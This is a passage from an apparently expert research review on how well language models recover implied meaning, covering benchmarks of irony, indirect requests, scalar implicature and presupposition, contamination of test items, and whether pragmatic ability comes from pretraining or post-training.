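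Mayn suspects that people also reach the contextual reading in the block game by default, with fairly little effort. In a picture-matching game, players became more confident over time whichever speaker they had, apparently because they first had to work out how to interpret the messages. In the block game, players' confidence rose only with the cooperative speaker. If people start with the right interpretation, a model that does the same is behaving as people do.

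It is also unclear which default a model would use. In the examples that Bila and colleagues print, the colour mentioned last is also the colour of the structure next to the new blocks, so a builder could succeed by copying either one. To separate the two, the instruction could ask for a red tower on the left, then a blue row on the right, and then two more blocks beside the red tower. A builder copying the last colour would choose blue, while one copying the neighbouring structure would choose red. Someone thinking about what the speaker expected them to know might well hesitate, and a model's certainty ratings could show whether its certainty also drops.

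### Later results on the same benchmark

The three models in the main experiment are from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Whitten and colleagues report some later results, but two of their three models are older than GPT-5.1. Their system reached 94.6% accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, 90.3% with GPT-4o and 96.0% with Nemotron-3, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from NVIDIA.

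These scores aren't zero-shot, and they don't reflect the language models alone. The prompt contains nine worked examples, and 15 hand-written rules add corrections when an instruction matches a known source of errors. Ordinary code then calculates how high each block sits. Without that code, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped to 65.9%, even though the model still had examples and could ask questions. Much of the difficulty for a smaller model is therefore in the geometry, so a low score on the raw task would be weak evidence that it had misunderstood the speaker.

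A newer model's success may also be harder to interpret. Bila and colleagues have published the interactive benchmark online, and Whitten and colleagues have released their prompts and code, so models trained since then may already have seen this game.

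## How well do models recover other kinds of implied meaning?

If the ability that lets a model fill in a missing colour is general, the model should also understand irony, indirect requests and evasive answers. In the broadest recent test, the best model outscored native speakers on most of the dialogue that both read. Smaller models are much less consistent, and even fairly large models miss many conventions of Indian languages.

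### Irony, jokes and indirect requests in two languages

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models without worked examples on 943 multiple-choice items each in English and Mandarin Chinese. They also switched off or minimised the models' built-in step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may understate what the newer models can do.

In each language, 165 of the items are very short stories that psychologists wrote for experiments with people. In one irony item, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone else and his friend laughs, "You are so slow!" In one indirect request, a wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband whether he is going out. Other stories involve a reply that openly breaks one of Grice's maxims, as when a woman tells her date that she lives on the moon because she doesn't want him to know her address. Each joke is missing its punchline, and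 the model has to pick it from five endings.

Another 718 items are indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, in a format Ruis and colleagues used in their earlier study of implicature. For example, someone asked whether they are a morning person replies that they are "more of a night owl". The last 60 items come from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language answered these 60, which are the only items with a human baseline.

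The table gives the English results for the phenomena discussed here. Gemini-3.5-Flash was the strongest of the eight models, and Llama-3.2-3B is a small open model.

| Task (English) | Random guessing | Llama-3.2-3B | Average of eight models | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: indirect requests and hints | 25% | 88% | 87% | 97% | – |
| Stories: broken maxims | 25% | 63% | 68% | 98% | – |
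| Stories: irony | 25% | 51% | 66% | 97% | – |
| Stories: jokes | 20% | 23% | 61% | 100% | – |
| Indirect yes-or-no answers | 50% | 63% | 70% | 86% | – |
| Sitcom: irony | 25% | 35% | 54% | 95% | 85% |
| Sitcom: broken maxims | 25% | 45% | 53% | 87% | 79% |
| Sitcom: jokes | 20% | 18% | 42% | 78% | 66% |

Gemini also beat the Chinese speakers on irony and jokes, and came within a point of them on broken maxims. Small differences mean little with ten people and 20 items per task, but there is no sign that Gemini lags behind people on this material. The other models mostly lag behind. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 68% on the English stories about jokes, irony and maxims, and 41% on the matching sitcom tasks. Every model did worse on the sitcoms than on the stories, in both languages.

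Models from Chinese developers scored 67% in English and 71% in Chinese, while those from developers in English-speaking countries scored 66% and 56%. The lower Chinese score in the second group comes almost entirely from the three Llama models, which each lost 11 to 15 points. Gemini scored 93% in both languages. This looks more like a weakness of the Llama family than a general handicap of models built in English-speaking countries, but Cao and colleagues warn that their data can't separate the two explanations.

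The English stories are nearly the same as those in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022), so the results can be compared over time. The seven models in the 2022 study did worst on jokes, irony and broken maxims, which are still the hardest stories for the average model in PILAPS. The best scores have changed far more than this order of difficulty. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the strongest models in the earlier study, chose the right punchline 55% of the time, while Gemini now chooses it every time.

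GPT-4 already did well on some material in November 2023. That month, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, tested models on 200 Chinese dialogues, also from *My Own Swordsman*. GPT-4 got 94% right, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 55%. Ten native speakers who answered a sample of 32 got 93.1%.

### Literal answers and unrelated answers

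Hu and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the models chose. In the garbage story, one wrong option is the literal reading, that the wife wants to know her husband's plans. Another is that she wants him to bring his friends over, and a third is that she wants him to spend more time with the family.

A model that picks the literal option has probably understood the sentence but inferred nothing beyond it. A model that picks the option about friends may not have understood the story at all, or it may have recognised that the wife was implying something but guessed wrongly what it was. Better training in pragmatics might help the first model, while the second may need better basic comprehension.

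The smallest models in the study chose answers more or less at random, and somewhat larger ones preferred the literal answer. Like people, the largest models usually chose the correct answer, and when they were wrong they mostly chose the literal one. Hu and colleagues infer that the larger models' failures are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the words.

Literal answers are still the models' most common mistake, making up 79% of their errors on the English stories in PILAPS. On Chinese sitcom irony, they made up 76% of the models' errors but only 15% of people's, although people made just 20 errors in total. When the models first had to describe what the speaker was thinking or intending, accuracy on the English stories rose from 73% to 76%, and the literal share of errors fell to 73%.

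A model can recognise that a speaker isn't being literal and still not know what they mean. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this with Chinese online comments in *You Really Didn't Get That?* Eight models wrote questions about the comments and answered questions written by other models. They averaged 68.7%, against 90.8% for people, and often recognised irony or playfulness but misidentified how it worked or what the commenter was using it to do.

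Models can also read too much into a remark. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes the situation around it. "Don't you feel cold?" is a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host sitting in a draught, but in another setting it could be an offer to turn on the heater. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling to carry groceries whether they need help. People heard an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

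The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67% on 400 difficult items, while people averaged 88%. This gap overstates the problem because the researchers chose the items partly for low agreement between models and people. The prompts also contained three worked examples, so the test was not zero-shot. Still, the grocery mistake points to a possible weakness in the other tests. The literal option in the irony and request stories is always wrong, so a model could score well by learning to avoid it. Adding stories where the speaker means exactly what they say would show whether a model does this.

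### Conventions from four Indian languages

For *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 578 new items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The items cover implicature, indirect requests and refusals, social conventions, coherence, and deixis (words like "here" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on the situation). Five open models with 8 to 111 billion parameters answered them. These results aren't zero-shot, because each prompt included three examples. Without the examples, the models often ignored the answer format. There is no human score for comparison.

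Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, at 86%. Scores averaged over the five models and five phenomena were about 88% in Hindi, 75% in Malayalam, 63% in Punjabi and 59% in Tamil. Social conventions were the easiest phenomenon, at about 79%, and deixis was the hardest, at 62%.

That ranking depends heavily on the task format. In a second task, the model had to say whether a statement follows from an utterance, contradicts it or does neither. Social conventions became the hardest phenomenon, at about 29%, below the one in three expected from guessing. Many of the individual scores are based on only about nine items, so any ranking of the phenomena is provisional.

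Some failures involve reference. A customer in a clothes shop asks in Hindi for "beech wala", the middle one. Hindi speakers take this to be the suit with the middle price, 5,000 rupees, but several models chose the one at 3,000. When a speaker said on a Friday that an exam was "next week on Monday", models also placed it seven days later instead of three.

Other failures involve sayings. In one example, a Punjabi parent says they will bathe in the Ganges once their daughter is married, a saying that expresses relief at fulfilling a major duty. All five models predicted a trip to the river. This is a gap in knowledge, like not knowing that garages sell petrol, and is weak evidence of how the models reason about speakers.

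When the models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the literal option 59% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Part of the difficulty may come from reading the script, since the items were in Latin letters, as many people type these languages. Switching to the native scripts raised multiple-choice accuracy from 70.6% to 76.5%.

### Presupposition

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Mia has stopped smoking" and "Mia hasn't stopped smoking" both presuppose that she used to smoke. None of the tests above isolates presupposition.

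*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 tasks and 28,000 items on implicature, presupposition, reference and deixis. Of the models tested, which were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, the best were about 15 points behind people on presupposition. In one item, a hotel guest demands a new room because he is "knee-deep in cockroaches", and Llama 2 answered that he doesn't assume the room is unhygienic.

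That is a bad mistake, but the example is a strange test of presupposition because the guest is complaining about the dirt more than taking it for granted. People's answers on this task agreed only weakly with the official ones (a correlation of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some apparent failures may reflect a poor answer key.

Conditional sentences are a harder case. People usually conclude from "If Ann has time, she'll bring her wetsuit" that Ann owns a wetsuit, whether or not she has time. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) describes recent work in which models broadly matched people's judgements of such sentences but relied on shallow pattern matching. Another test is to put a false assumption into a question and see whether the model accepts it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) does this and also asks models to judge answers to such questions.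 There is less evidence about current models here than for irony or indirect requests.

### Guessing a number from a clue

Multiple-choice tests show the model the right interpretation among the options. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a party game called Wavelength. A speaker sees a secret number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot at 0 and cold at 100, and gives a short clue to help others guess it. For a target of 70, one person wrote "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average.

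The researchers built 100 English problems from 50 pairs of opposites, recruited 708 people in the United States, and tested 13 models without worked examples. The largest models came nearly as close to the target as people did, and the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. However, each model was overconfident, concentrating its guesses on a few numbers, while people's guesses were more spread out. The models were also worse at giving clues than at interpreting them.

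These results are impressive for such a wide range of concepts, but they may not show much reasoning about speakers, because a listener who knows how cold early winter is will guess well without it. When Qiu and colleagues added the Rational Speech Act calculation to the models' guesses, accuracy hardly improved. They suggest that the guesses were too concentrated for the calculation to change much, or that the models were already doing something similar.

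### Does success on one kind predict success on another?

Models that are good at one kind of implied meaning tend to be good at others. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on 16 sets of pragmatic questions and 22 sets about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Models' average scores on the two groups correlated at 0.68. After controlling for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on two tests of general language ability did.

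This is consistent with a shared ability but doesn't establish one. Larger models are better at most things, and two language tests can't measure everything else that improves with scale, such as general reasoning and world knowledge.

Llama-3.2-3B correctly interpreted 88% of the indirect requests and hints in the English stories, slightly more than the average model, but did little better than chance on jokes. It scored only 37% on the matched Chinese requests and hints. The model may simply read Chinese poorly, but its success in English still doesn't seem to reflect a general ability to work out what speakers want.

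A model that recognises indirect requests may just have learned common English ways of asking for things. Hu and colleagues removed the stories from their test and left only the speaker's remark and the question. For both people and models, accuracy fell most for irony and much less for indirect requests. A remark like "I am getting cold" is recognisable as a request almost anywhere, whereas "It is so pleasant here" could be sincere. The better models also did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers scrambled the words of the stories, which suggests that individual words provided many of the clues.

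PUB's results give a similar reason for caution. Two of its tasks use the same figurative sentences to test whether models can tell if one speaker agrees with the other. In one task, the second speaker always begins by saying yes but may be sarcastic. Models with more than 13 billion parameters scored about 13 points lower on that task, while people did equally well on both. Those models are now old. Gemini's scores are consistently high, so they can't show whether it has one ability or many well-learned habits.

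### When the test items are public

Hu and colleagues published a link to their stories in 2022, so later models may have trained on them, which could inflate their scores relative to those of earlier models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found questions from MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, on the open web. Models' accuracy fell when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects with the most exposure. Larger models also memorise more, according to research summarised in *WinoWhat* (2025), so memorisation and real improvement would both make scores rise steadily with model size.

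*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), however, found no link between models' exposure to language-understanding tests and how well they performed on altered versions. The paper takes this as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but not as proof that the models hadn't seen the test items.

The Chinese stories in PILAPS offer a rough check on memorisation, because Cao and colleagues adapted them from the English ones and changed names and cultural details. A model that had memorised only the English wording should do worse on them. Gemini's average fell from 97% in English to 95% in Chinese, while the average for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the next best model, rose from 88% to 89%. Word-for-word memory is therefore an unlikely explanation for their scores, although a model might still carry a remembered answer from one language to another. DeepSeek also got only 66% of the English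 indirect answers right, even though they come from a dataset that has been public since 2020.

The sitcom scripts are online too. Cao and colleagues replaced the characters' names and condensed the scenes, but they kept the dialogue, and the correct ending of each joke is the original punchline. A model trained on the script could recognise it. Gemini's 12-point lead over English speakers on jokes is therefore weak evidence that it understands jokes better. Its leads on irony and broken maxims are more convincing, because the researchers wrote those answer options.

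## Does the ability come from pretraining or from later training?

In 2022, the ability seemed to come from later training. Base models did little better than chance on a simple test of implied meaning, while some of OpenAI's post-trained models did much better. Recent base models score about as well on that test as those post-trained models did, so a good part of the ability now seems to come from pretraining. Post-training still has a large effect, but it is hard to tell how much of that effect is new understanding and how much is better use of what the model had already learned.

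### The yes-or-no test

In *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply to a yes-or-no question only implies the answer. In one, Esther asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan replies "I wore gloves." The researchers made two versions of each exchange, one ending with a statement that the reply meant yes and the other with a statement that it meant no. A model got an exchange right if it gave the correct version the higher probability. It didn't have to follow an instruction or write an answer, so base models were at no obvious disadvantage.

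Small changes in wording can affect a model's score, so Ruis and colleagues put every exchange into six templates and averaged the results. Three templates were ordinary sentences ending in "which means no" or "which means yes", and the other three used labels such as "Question", "Response" and "Meaning". Twenty people each answered a quarter of the items and averaged 86%.

The models fell into four groups. The first was base models, such as GPT-3 and OPT, and the better ones scored around 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The second was BlenderBot, which its developers had trained further on dialogue, and it scored 53%. The third was T0 and Flan-T5, which had been trained further on large collections of standard language tasks, and the best of these scored 63%. The fourth was OpenAI's instruction-following models, trained by a method that the company hadn't published. The best of them,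 a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored 72%, compared with about 58% for the base version of the same size.

At the time, this looked like good evidence that the right kind of post-training creates the ability. Making base models bigger didn't reliably help, and GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly better than the version with 175 billion. With up to 30 worked examples in the prompt, the best model outside OpenAI's group still reached only 67%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 71% to 81%. If the base models could already interpret the replies and only needed to be shown the task, the examples should have helped them more.

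The base models did better on some kinds of implication than others, though. Cohere-52B got 74% right when the implication came from the usual meaning of a word, as when "Some" answers "You know all these people?" It got only 52% right when the reply depended on the situation, as when someone turns down a nightcap by saying they have to get up early. OpenAI's best model scored 79% and 60% on the same two kinds of item, and Ruis and colleagues emphasise that even this model fell far short of people, who scored 83% on the second kind. The models had apparently learned some conventions from pretraining by then, but not much about using the situation to interpret a reply.

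The final version of the study, published in 2023, was retitled *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, with a subtitle about the importance of fine-tuning strategy. It added newer assistants, including GPT-4. Its main finding was that models tuned on instructions written for individual examples did much better than the rest, including models whose instructions were written once for a whole dataset. This claim is narrower than the one in the original title and fits the results better, since one group of models had been well ahead of the others from the start.

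The scores themselves are now out of date. In PILAPS, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 86% on indirect answers of this kind, about the same as the human participants in 2022.

### Following models through training

The 2023 conclusion rested mainly on commercial models, whose training outsiders could not inspect. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, avoided this problem by using open models whose developers release a copy from each training stage. They compared six models after pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training, and added four Qwen3 base models, for a total of 22 versions.

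Each item in their test has two replies that convey the same thing in different ways. For example, someone asks a colleague on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," and the other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker is trying to do with one of the replies and why a person might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 pairs they all approved, about half of the total.

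GPT-4.1 then scored each of the models' explanations out of 10 against the reference, and afterwards chose the better of two explanations from different stages. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 6. Scores generally rose with each stage, and preference-trained models mostly got 8 or more. The table shows the share of comparisons that the later stage won.

| Model | Instruction-tuned against base | Preference-trained against instruction-tuned | Preference-trained against base |
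|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

The exception is OLMo-2-32B, whose base version beat its instruction-tuned version. This would be surprising if instruction tuning gave models the ability. A strong base model may already be able to explain the replies, with instruction tuning mostly changing how it writes.

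The other margins are large, but they probably overstate how much understanding post-training adds. The task is to write a clear paragraph of explanation, and post-training improves that kind of writing. A base model might correctly interpret the second reply as a joke about the speaker's habits but still write a rambling explanation. The judge could also give higher scores to explanations that resemble the references, which came from another OpenAI model. Yu and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ratings on a sample of 150 answers. The judge was least reliable for preference-trained models, which it rated highest. The correlation was about 0.65 for those models and 0.85 for base and instruction-tuned ones.

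The base models also had some help in reaching their score of 6. Every prompt began with a template that includes sample answers and is meant to get coherent, helpful responses out of models without post-training. Yu and colleagues call the test zero-shot because the samples don't show the task itself.

Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they repeated the old yes-or-no test with newer base models. OLMo-2 scored 72% with 7 billion parameters, 71% with 13 billion and 76% with 32 billion, close to the score of OpenAI's best post-trained model in 2022. Qwen3 scored 64% with 0.6 billion parameters, higher than the base version of GPT-3, which has nearly 300 times as many. Because these are base models, whatever ability they have to interpret indirect answers developed before any training as assistants.

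More training text may be part of the reason. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and OLMo-2 on between four and six trillion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored slightly higher on the explanation task than an OLMo-2 model with 7 billion. But the two families differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The base models' scores are harder to interpret for two reasons. The exchanges are public, so newer models may have been trained on them. Recent web text also contains a lot of chatbot conversation and material written as instructions and answers, so a recent base model may have already learned some of what post-training teaches, which would make it an imperfect baseline for the comparison.

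### Training on implied meaning itself

If post-training can create a general ability, training on one kind of implied meaning should help with others. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) tested this by training three small models, of about one to two billion parameters, on roughly 66,000 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, about half of them written by GPT-4o-mini. Some copies of each model learned to give only the correct label, yes or no. Others learned to write a short explanation before the label, for instance that "It never sleeps" implies that a neighbourhood in New York is crowded and busy.

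Explanations helped a lot in supervised training. Gemma-2-2B's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) was 70 before training, 82 after training on labels alone, and 93 after training on both labels and explanations. The score of 93 matches that of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B without extra training. In preference training, however, the explanations made Gemma slightly worse. The test items came from the same sources as the training data, so these results are little evidence of how broadly the ability generalises.

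Sravanthi and colleagues ran Gemma on other tasks and report that models trained on explanations scored an average of 16.1 points higher than models trained on labels. But label training had sometimes left Gemma worse than it started. Relative to Gemma's scores before this training, supervised training with explanations added less than two points on each of two tests of figurative language. It raised the score from 16 to 69 on a test of reference and from 17 to 44 on presupposition.

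Those last two gains are large, but they start from scores so low that something other than pragmatics was probably going wrong. On presupposition, Gemma's average recall across the possible answers rose only from 51% to 58%, and a model that always gives the same answer to a two-way question gets 50%. So the training may mainly have stopped Gemma from giving one answer nearly every time, which is useful but isn't the same as learning what speakers take for granted.

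*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) retested an adapted version of the method on Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already had post-training, and found little transfer. Accuracy on yes-or-no implicatures rose from 80% to 83%, which isn't surprising because the training data included variations on those items. Accuracy on Hu and colleagues' stories fell from 73% to 70%, well within the margin of error. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues (2024), which applies preference training to questions about everyday social situations, did no better.

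Park and colleagues' own method worked better, and it uses neither human-labelled examples nor a stronger model as a teacher. The model first writes thousands of questions about implied meaning and discards the half it rates less likely to be good. It then answers the rest using a prompt to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. The researchers keep the answers that the model grades as correct and train it to reason the same way without the prompt. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a copy of the model without this training grades as correct.

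For Qwen3-14B, this training raised accuracy from 82% to 86% on the stories, from 83% to 87% on yes-or-no implicatures, and from 72% to 80% on metonymy, where a speaker names one thing to refer to a related one. All three final scores are within a point of the human scores. The average gain was 5.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a version of the training that used a more general prompt about context. Comparing alternatives therefore seems to help, though training without it achieved more than half of the gain.

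Apart from the prompts and a few sample questions, very little information about pragmatics entered this process from outside. A model probably couldn't learn an ability from its own answers unless it already had most of it. More likely, the training made the model do by habit what it could already do when told to. This is close to the distilled habit described earlier, although the model still writes out its reasoning. However, Qwen3-14B had already been through post-training, so we can't infer from this result what its base model could do.

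The training also didn't reduce every kind of mistake. On the stories, the number of overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15, but inferences that the story didn't support did not become less common. Looking past the literal words and not inferring too much may be partly separate skills.

### Does post-training create the ability or bring it out?

Post-training may teach models to work out what speakers mean, an ability that base models mostly lack. Alternatively, base models may already have learned this ability from text but use it unreliably, and post-training makes it easier to elicit.

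The second reading needs an explanation of how predicting text could teach a model about speakers, and Andreas (2022) offers one in *Language Models as Agent Models*. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a network can predict their text better if it infers those beliefs and desires. For example, if a character in a story answers the offer of a nightcap with "I've gotta get up early," a network that recognises the refusal will predict that he reaches for his coat rather than pours a drink. Andreas conjectures that language models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what the models write.

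Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When he set that activity to the average for the first type, the network produced statements that fit that type 89% of the time.

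So a network trained only to predict text can learn to track something about authors that nobody labelled. But these authors differ only in which facts they believe. To infer "blue" from a missing colour, a model also needs some idea of what the speaker expects the listener to know, or at least a habit that gives the same result. Andreas describes the evidence from real models as covering narrow aspects of belief and intention, and all of it is in English. His conjecture makes it plausible that pragmatic competence comes from pretraining, but does not show that it does.

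It also suggests why a base model might have the ability and not use it. A base model imitates many kinds of writers, including people who miss the point, take things literally or answer sarcastically. Only post-training trains it to act as a cooperative listener. Andreas describes an experiment in which models answered tricky questions truthfully 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 58% of the time with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". The weights were the same in both cases, so the models must have been able to answer more questions truthfully than they did with the ordinary prompt. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) applies a similar approach to implied meaning, using prompts that draw on theories of pragmatics, without further training.

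For recent models, the second reading seems closer to the truth, at least for indirect answers. Their base versions do well on a test that asks only for probabilities, and a model can improve a lot by training on its own outputs. But the base models tested in 2022 mostly failed the same easy test, even with dozens of examples, so they may have lacked the ability. If so, each reading could be right about a different generation of model, and the contribution of post-training would depend on how much the base model already knows. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* lists both model size and post-training as predictors of pragmatic competence, but it relies on the same studies by Ruis and Yu and their colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

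A few fairly small experiments would help settle this. Yu and colleagues report yes-or-no scores only for base models, so the obvious next step is to run the same probability test on the instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions. If they score about the same as the base model, most of the gain on the explanation task came from better writing. If they score far higher, post-training has changed the interpretation itself, although it could have done so by strengthening a tendency the base model already had.

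To separate those two possibilities, researchers could tune a base model only on requests that mean exactly what they say, such as translations and sums. If its understanding of implied meaning improved as much as it does under normal post-training, the tuning must have brought out an ability the model already had. If it improved only after training on implied meaning, and only for the kinds in the training data, that would suggest the training had created separate habits rather than a general ability. Repeating the experiment with base models whose pretraining text contained no chatbot conversations would also help.

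Another approach is to sample many answers from a base model and see whether any are good. This could work with open explanations, but not with yes-or-no questions, where guessing soon produces the right answer. Researchers could also try to decode the speaker's intention from a model's internal activity before and after tuning, so that the result wouldn't depend on how the model words its answers.

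The block game needs its own version of these tests, because Bila and colleagues' main results come only from finished assistants. Researchers could give a base model the rules of the grid and the instruction to stack two more blocks, then compare the probabilities it gives to two blue blocks and two red ones in the right place. They could also use complete instructions to check whether it can handle the coordinates. If it can, and it gives blue a much higher probability in the first test, pretraining is enough for this inference.

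## Do the results survive a change in how the model is tested?

Testing a base model in the block game would mean comparing the probabilities it gives to different structures. Most studies of finished assistants instead ask a question and grade the answer. The two methods barely agreed in a 2026 comparison on implied meaning, which suggests they may not measure the same ability. Small changes in a question can also change scores a lot.

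### Two ways to measure one inference

Take the familiar step from "some" to "not all", as when people hear "Some students passed" and infer that others failed.

Direct probability measurement looks for the inference in the probabilities that a model gives to text. The researcher places each of two sentences after the original and compares

P("Not all students passed" | "Some students passed") with P("All students passed" | "Some students passed").

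If the first is higher, the model counts as having drawn the inference.

Metalinguistic prompting asks the model about the sentence. In one version, the researcher asks whether you can conclude from "Some students passed" that "Not all students passed", then asks the same about "All students passed", and calculates

log P("Yes" | question about "not all") − log P("Yes" | question about "all").

A positive result counts as the model drawing the inference. In another version of the test, the model sees both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and the researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to the two numbers.

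Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy developed this comparison in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models on predicting the last word of a sentence, on grammar, and on plausibility (an archer is more likely to release an arrow than an interview). Measuring probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as prompting. The two methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned something about language even if it answers questions about language badly.

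None of their tests involved implied meaning, which is harder to measure directly. A model that has learned English grammar should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that is otherwise the same. But an implied sentence needn't be a probable continuation. Someone who has just said "Some students passed" has little reason to add "Not all students passed", because the listener has probably inferred it already.

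### Words that invite the inference to different degrees

People readily infer "not all" from "some", but they are less inclined to infer "not hot" from "warm". Linguists call this variation between words scalar diversity. It is a demanding test because a model that always drew the inference would match people on "some" but draw it too often for "warm". *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that attempts to push models towards non-literal readings could erase these differences.

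*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared the two methods on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent". Cho used GPT-4o to help write 100 sentences for each pair, giving 6,000 items. The study tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

Direct measurement gave lower scores in nearly every condition. The Qwen models scored very low under direct measurement but often close to 100% when choosing between two sentences. Correlations between the methods were usually between 0.10 and 0.25, and sometimes negative.

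Cho also ranked the word pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and measured how steeply accuracy fell along the list. A slope near zero means the model treated all the pairs alike.

| Method | Flan-T5 Large | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability | −1.17 | −0.29 |
| Yes-or-no question | −2.37 | −2.25 |
| Choice of two sentences | −2.24 | 0.00 |
| Same choice, with a "helpful writing assistant" opening | −2.16 | −1.91 |

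Qwen2-7B distinguished between words when it answered yes or no, but not when it chose between two sentences. It did so again when the prompt described it as a helpful writing assistant. Cho concludes that such behaviour comes from an interaction between a model's internal probabilities and the task, and is not a stable competence that any one method captures.

The measurements certainly disagree, but we can conclude less about the models' competence, because flaws in the methods could have caused much of the disagreement. In the direct test, a model could understand the implication and still fail, because the inferred sentence usually contains an extra "not", which tends to lower its probability. For example, if a model gives "not" a probability of 10% after "The movie is good. The movie is", then "The movie is not excellent" gets a higher probability than "The movie is excellent" only if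 "excellent" is more than ten times as probable after "not" as it is without it.

The format that asks the model to choose between two sentences has a different problem. In Cho's description, the inferred sentence is always option 1, and Cho doesn't mention averaging the results over both orders, as Hu and Levy did. Seven of the nine Qwen results in this format have a slope of exactly zero, as they would if the model always answered "1".

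Cho doesn't report how either method's results correlate with human ratings, and the slopes are a doubtful substitute because it isn't clear whether the list is ordered by people's judgements or by each model's own scores. For Flan-T5 Large, accuracy falls along the list under both methods, yet the two sets of results hardly correlate with each other. They should correlate better if the list were in the same order both times, so the order may differ between conditions. If it does, a steep slope shows that a model distinguishes between words, but not that it does so in the way people do.

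*Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) also reports lower scores from direct measurement than from question answering, but the models it measured directly were much older and weaker, so the gap could come from the models or the method. On 36 items, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa scored 44% and 56% by direct measurement, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash scored 81% and 86% by answering questions, and people scored 92%. GPT-Neo and RoBERTa also got fewer than half of the items right when the speaker meant exactly what the words said, so their low scores don't show a particular weakness with implied meaning.

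Cancelability could be a better direct measure. Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, suggest placing the same follow-up sentence after an implied statement and an explicit one. "In fact, all of them did" makes sense after "Some students passed" but contradicts "Not all students passed", so it should be much more probable after the first sentence. Because the follow-up is the same both times, an extra "not" can't distort the comparison.

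A model that took "some" literally would pass this test too, since that meaning is compatible with "all". Researchers could add a third version, "At least some students passed", which doesn't usually suggest that others failed. If the model infers "not all" from plain "some", a follow-up saying that everyone passed should be less probable after "some" than after "at least some". Researchers can get the probabilities needed for this comparison from open models, but not from many commercial ones.

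### Small changes in the question

Korde and Resnik repeated the yes-or-no test by Ruis and colleagues with newer models. Three of the six original prompts began with "Finish the following text:". With these prompts, Cohere's Command R+ got about 1% of the answers right. When Korde and Resnik added "with yes or no" to the instruction, it got about 79% right.

We can infer almost nothing from the 1% score about how the model interpreted the replies, because at most 2.5% of its responses contained a recognisable yes or no. Adding one worked example to the same three prompts raised the scores to between 62% and 66%. So when examples improve a model's score, the model may mostly be learning the answer format.

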